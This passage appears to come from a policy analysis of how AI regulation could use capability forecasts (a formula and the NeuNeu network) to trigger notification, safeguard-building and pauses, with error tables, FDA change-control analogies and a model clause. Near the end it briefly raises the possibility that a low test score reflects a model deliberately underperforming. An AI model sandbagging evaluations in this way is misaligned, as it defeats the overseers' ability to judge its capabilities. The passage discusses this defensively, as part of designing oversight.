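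- ignore capability forecasts and rely on fixed compute steps or frequent cheap tests

The designs that use both predictors differ mainly in what happens when one forecast is above its trigger and the other is below.

### One binding predictor

A binding formula suits a pause or a legal exemption, because someone will probably contest the decision and both sides can argue about the same constants and runs. The main danger is that the network's advisory forecast has no effect. If the formula forecasts 50% and the network 59%, the rule requires no action, and a developer in a hurry has little reason to find out why the forecasts differ. The rule could at least require the developer to explain in writing, before the run continues, why it thinks the network's forecast is wrong.

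Making the network's forecast binding works better for decisions that come up often, such as whether to bring forward the next round of tests. New results arrive regularly, so a bad predictor won't stay in use for long. But the network's validation can stop applying without anyone noticing. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that their network extrapolated less well to larger models when it worked without a formula. The rule should therefore state which model sizes, designs and training methods the validation covers, and fall back on the formula for anything else. A leading developer's next model will usually be outside that range, so the network's forecast would seldom be binding for the most important runs.

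### Letting either predictor trigger the duty

Suppose a model will score exactly 60%, the threshold, and each predictor has a 5% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). In practice the errors will be related, because the same new training method can surprise both predictors. For normally distributed errors with correlation ρ,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \Phi_2(-1.64,\,-1.64;\,\rho)$$

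where Φ₂ is the probability that two standard normal variables with that correlation both fall below the values given. With a correlation of 0.5, it comes to about 1.2%.

In exchange, a larger number of harmless models will trigger the duty. The table uses the margins worked out earlier (7.3 points for the formula and 4.1 for NeuNeu) and assumes a correlation of 0.5.

| What starts the duty | Chance of missing a model that will score 60% | Chance of a false alarm for a model that will score 55% |
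|---|---|---|
| Formula | 5% | 70% |
| Network | 5% | 36% |
| Either one | 1.2% | 74% |
| Both together | 8.8% | 31% |
| Network with a 5.6-point margin | 1.2% | 60% |

Switching from the network alone to the either-one rule prevents about 4 misses per 100 dangerous models and adds about 38 false alarms per 100 harmless ones. If dangerous and harmless models are equally common, switching is worthwhile when a miss is more than about 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one model in ten is dangerous, a miss has to be more than about 90 times as bad.

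The last row of the table weakens the case for the either-one rule. If the rule-writer trusts the network's error figures, widening the network's margin to 5.6 points gives the same protection with fewer false alarms and makes the formula unnecessary.

The case for the either-one rule is that those figures may be wrong. Suppose the network's forecasts turn out 5 points too low for a new type of model. Even with the wider margin, the network would miss about 40% of models that will score 60%. Under the either-one rule, the formula would still catch 95% of them, however badly the network did. The rule protects against one predictor failing, which justifies its false alarms when the next model differs a lot from those used to calculate the error figures. It doesn't help if both predictors fail together, and a predictor that fails by forecasting too high will trigger the duty constantly.

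Anthropic already has a threshold for AI research that either of two conditions can meet, though it doesn't use these predictors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats the threshold as met when the company observes or expects the doubled pace of progress, or when its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 securities filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". One day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

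But other parts of the policy depend on whether a particular model crosses the threshold. Anthropic promises an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. If only expected future models cross it, it is unclear from the policy whether the promise applies yet. A rule-writer can avoid this by stating whether a forecast about future models triggers duties that attach to current ones.

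### A correction that can only tighten the rule

NCPL adds a learned correction to a formula's forecast, and a rule could accept the correction only when it points towards more danger:

$$\text{binding forecast} = \text{formula} + \max(0,\ \text{correction})$$

If the formula forecasts 51%, a correction of +6 points raises the binding forecast to 57%, while a correction of −6 points leaves it at 51%. Basel's output floor is more lenient because a bank can use its own model to reduce the requirement, up to a limit.

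This design suits safeguards that take months to build, where an underestimate does the most harm. It would also have ignored the corrections that sometimes made NCPL underestimate the largest models even more than the formula did.

Because only positive corrections count, the rule gets a little stricter even if the network is useless. Corrections that were pure noise with a standard deviation of 3 points would still add 1.2 points to the average forecast. The rule-writer can allow for that in the margin. More seriously, the developer gains nothing from a good network and could comply by using one that always returns zero, so someone else should build and run the correction.

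Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers could train a shared version of NCPL on pooled public runs, and that each user would then fine-tune it on their own runs. A regulator could keep the shared version, but it would also have to do the fine-tuning, since a developer could otherwise use that step to remove the model's corrections. The regulator would also need past runs from every company it covers, because NCPL takes the source of a run as an input and fits a separate baseline formula to each source's runs.

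### Doing without a capability forecast

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) describes a way to use cheap tests to decide which models need expensive ones. The study, which an outside expert wrote for the European Commission's science service, proposes giving every general-purpose model an inexpensive test of general ability and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored low and raised no concerns would generally need no more safety tests. Stronger models, and any meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would also be tested for particular dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

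This design works best when the duty is itself more testing, because starting a few weeks late does little harm. It also gives a developer no forecast to manipulate. Its main weakness is that the duty can start too late, since a test of an existing model can't give months of warning. Fixed compute steps can start a duty earlier, but they miss models that gain ability without much extra compute, and choosing the step size requires guessing how fast ability grows.

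Vanschoren's proposed "dual-trigger" framework would classify models on a combination of general capability and demonstrated harmful tendencies. A law would have to specify whether one of these is enough. In the example above, requiring two signals instead of accepting either one raises the chance of a miss from 1.2% to 8.8%.

### Matching the design to the duty

The either-one rule is fine for notifications, because a false alarm wastes only a letter and some staff time. It is also reasonable for starting work on safeguards, though a false alarm there wastes more resources. Anthropic's policy similarly states that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding requirements, may be sensible.

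The formula's forecast should determine whether the developer must pause, but a high forecast from the network could still require the developer to run a direct test. For a legal exemption, the dangerous error is wrongly exempting a model, so the developer should have to show that each predictor's forecast is below its own trigger.

### What the text has to fix

Whichever design the rule-writer picks, the text should settle:

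- the quantity predicted, including the exact test, the question format, the tools and the number of attempts the model gets
- the data, with a rule for which past runs go into the fit and a cut-off date
- the version, with a number and a digital fingerprint of the file, so that anyone can tell whether it has changed
- the margin, stated as an acceptable chance of a miss and converted into points from the predictor's latest error record
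- who runs each predictor, and who checks the inputs
- what the developer publishes, and when
- what happens when the predictors disagree
- when a forecast expires, both by date and after a change of plan
- how a measured result overrides a forecast

A measured score above the threshold should always override a lower forecast. If the score is below the threshold but the forecast was above it, the low score may reflect deliberate underperformance, so an outside evaluator should repeat the test before the developer relies on it.

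The text should also specify what happens if the duty starts before the safeguards are ready. In an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised in that case to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". That promise is hard to enforce without a deadline or a list of interim measures.

### Changing the predictor later

Reviewing every refit of a predictor would be slow, but without review a developer could refit until it got the answer it wanted. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical devices that use machine learning, because manufacturers often retrain the software after approval.

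Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. In a webinar on FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials explained that a plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer must set the pass mark for those tests before retraining.

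One example from the webinar is software that takes images with the help of an imaging drug and highlights possible cancers in them. The plan allows retraining to make the software faster, as long as its accuracy does not fall below a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go straight into use. The manufacturer has to apply again to use the software with a different dose of the drug, because the plan doesn't cover doses.

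A plan for a capability predictor could let the developer add newly finished runs, then either re-estimate the constants or retrain the network with the same settings. Changing the equation, benchmark or type of model would need approval. Each refit would have to forecast the largest held-out runs at least as accurately as the approved version did.

Small changes can add up. If the plan accepts any refit that lowers forecasts by less than a point, ten refits of half a point each will lower them by 5 points without breaking the rule. FDA therefore recommends comparing each changed version with the device as it was before any changes. Similarly, when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one, the U.S. Code allows comparison only with the version FDA originally authorised, not with later versions made under a plan.

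*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The updated version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original and do no worse than the previous version among subgroups of patients. An updated predictor should have to pass both comparisons too. It would make sense to apply the limit only to refits that lower forecasts, so that a developer can respond immediately to evidence that models are improving faster than expected.

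FDA also recommends that a manufacturer have only one authorised plan at a time, with a version number that appears in the authorisation letter. The same rule for predictors would stop a developer from keeping several approved versions and using whichever gave the lowest forecast. *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, guidelines that FDA wrote with the Canadian and British regulators, adds that a plan can include ways to detect and reverse a change that fails its criteria. A developer could do this by keeping the old version of the predictor running until the next measured result.

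These plans cover only foreseeable changes, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* notes that makers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee them. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, reports that in November 2025 FDA was still asking how specific a plan could be for devices that use generative AI. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act has a similar exemption for planned changes to high-risk systems but does not specify how detailed the plan must be. The changes most likely to break a capability predictor, such as the arrival of reasoning models, are the hardest to plan for. When one happens, the rule should fall back on direct tests until someone revalidates the predictor.

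The commitment also needs rules for how it can be changed. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists a revised AI research threshold among the changes since the previous report. The company's board approves each change and the company publishes a record of the differences, which is good practice. But a new version can be published on the day it takes effect, and the procedure doesn't exempt models already in training. The rules can also stay the same for months, since Anthropic still listed the July version as the latest on 2 December. A binding commitment should not depend on the rules happening to stay the same, and could say that a looser threshold applies only to training runs that start after the change.

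### A model clause

The clause below uses the either-one rule for notification and preparation, and a binding formula for a pause. Its triggers come from the error figures for NeuNeu and the logistic formula, and its time limits are invented. A real rule would therefore need its own numbers.

1. The threshold is a score of 60% by the finished model on Test T, under the published testing instructions.
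2. The developer forecasts this score with Formula 1.0 before training starts. An independent evaluator forecasts it with Network 1.0 after a fifth of the run, and the developer then updates its own forecast.
3. The developer must notify the regulator, or start building the listed safeguards, when either forecast reaches the trigger for that duty. It must pause the run when the formula's forecast reaches the pause trigger, unless the safeguards are in place.
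4. If only the network reaches its pause trigger, or the forecasts differ by more than 8 points, the evaluator must test the current model within 14 days. The developer may not use more than a further 10% of the planned compute until the evaluator reports the result.
5. A forecast expires after 90 days, or when the developer changes the design or training data or raises planned compute by more than 10%. If a forecast expires or the evaluator withdraws it, the duty to build safeguards applies until a new forecast replaces it.
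6. A measured score of 60% or more starts every duty immediately. A lower score for the finished model ends the duties once the evaluator has reproduced it and investigated any shortfall of more than 8 points from either forecast.
7. The developer must publish each forecast within 7 days, with the predictor's version and past errors. Anyone may object, and the evaluator must reply in writing within 21 days. The duties continue in the meantime.
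8. A new version of a predictor applies only to runs that have not started, unless it raises the forecast. The regulator must approve any change outside the approved change plan.

| Duty | Formula's trigger | Network's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator | 49.6% | 54.2% |
| Start building safeguards | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| Pause the run | 56.2% | 57.9% (leads only to a test) |

Suppose the formula forecasts 51% and the network 57%. Before training, the developer has only the formula's forecast, which is high enough to require only a notification. After a fifth of the run, the developer gets the network's forecast, which is high enough to require it to start building safeguards. Neither forecast is high enough to require a pause.

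The six-point gap doesn't require a direct test. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the difference between the two forecasts has a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, so a gap of at least 6 points should occur about one time in eight even with both predictors working normally. A gap of more than 8 points should occur only about one time in 25.

Making the network's forecast binding would also have required safeguards here. The one-way correction would have required them too, since it raises the binding forecast to 57%. Making the formula's forecast binding would not have required them, because 51% is below its trigger for that duty. Without a capability forecast, the outcome would depend on the compute step or the latest test.

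The developer could reasonably complain that the safeguards will probably be unnecessary. The formula gives the model about a 2% chance of reaching 60%, and the network gives it about 11%. Even if the network is right, nearly nine in ten such models won't need the safeguards, so building them is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 8 times as bad as a false alarm. The developer can object to the network's forecast, but even if that forecast is withdrawn, clause 5 keeps the duty in force until there is a new one. Otherwise the developer could escape the duty by discrediting the less convenient predictor.

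Suppose the finished model scores 61%. Every duty applies, and the developer can't release the model until the safeguards are ready. If the run took five months, the network's warning came four months before the end, which may not have been enough time to prepare them. For work on the safeguards to start before training, the rule-writer would have to lower the formula's trigger from 52.7% to 51%, which amounts to treating a miss as about 45 times as bad as a false alarm.
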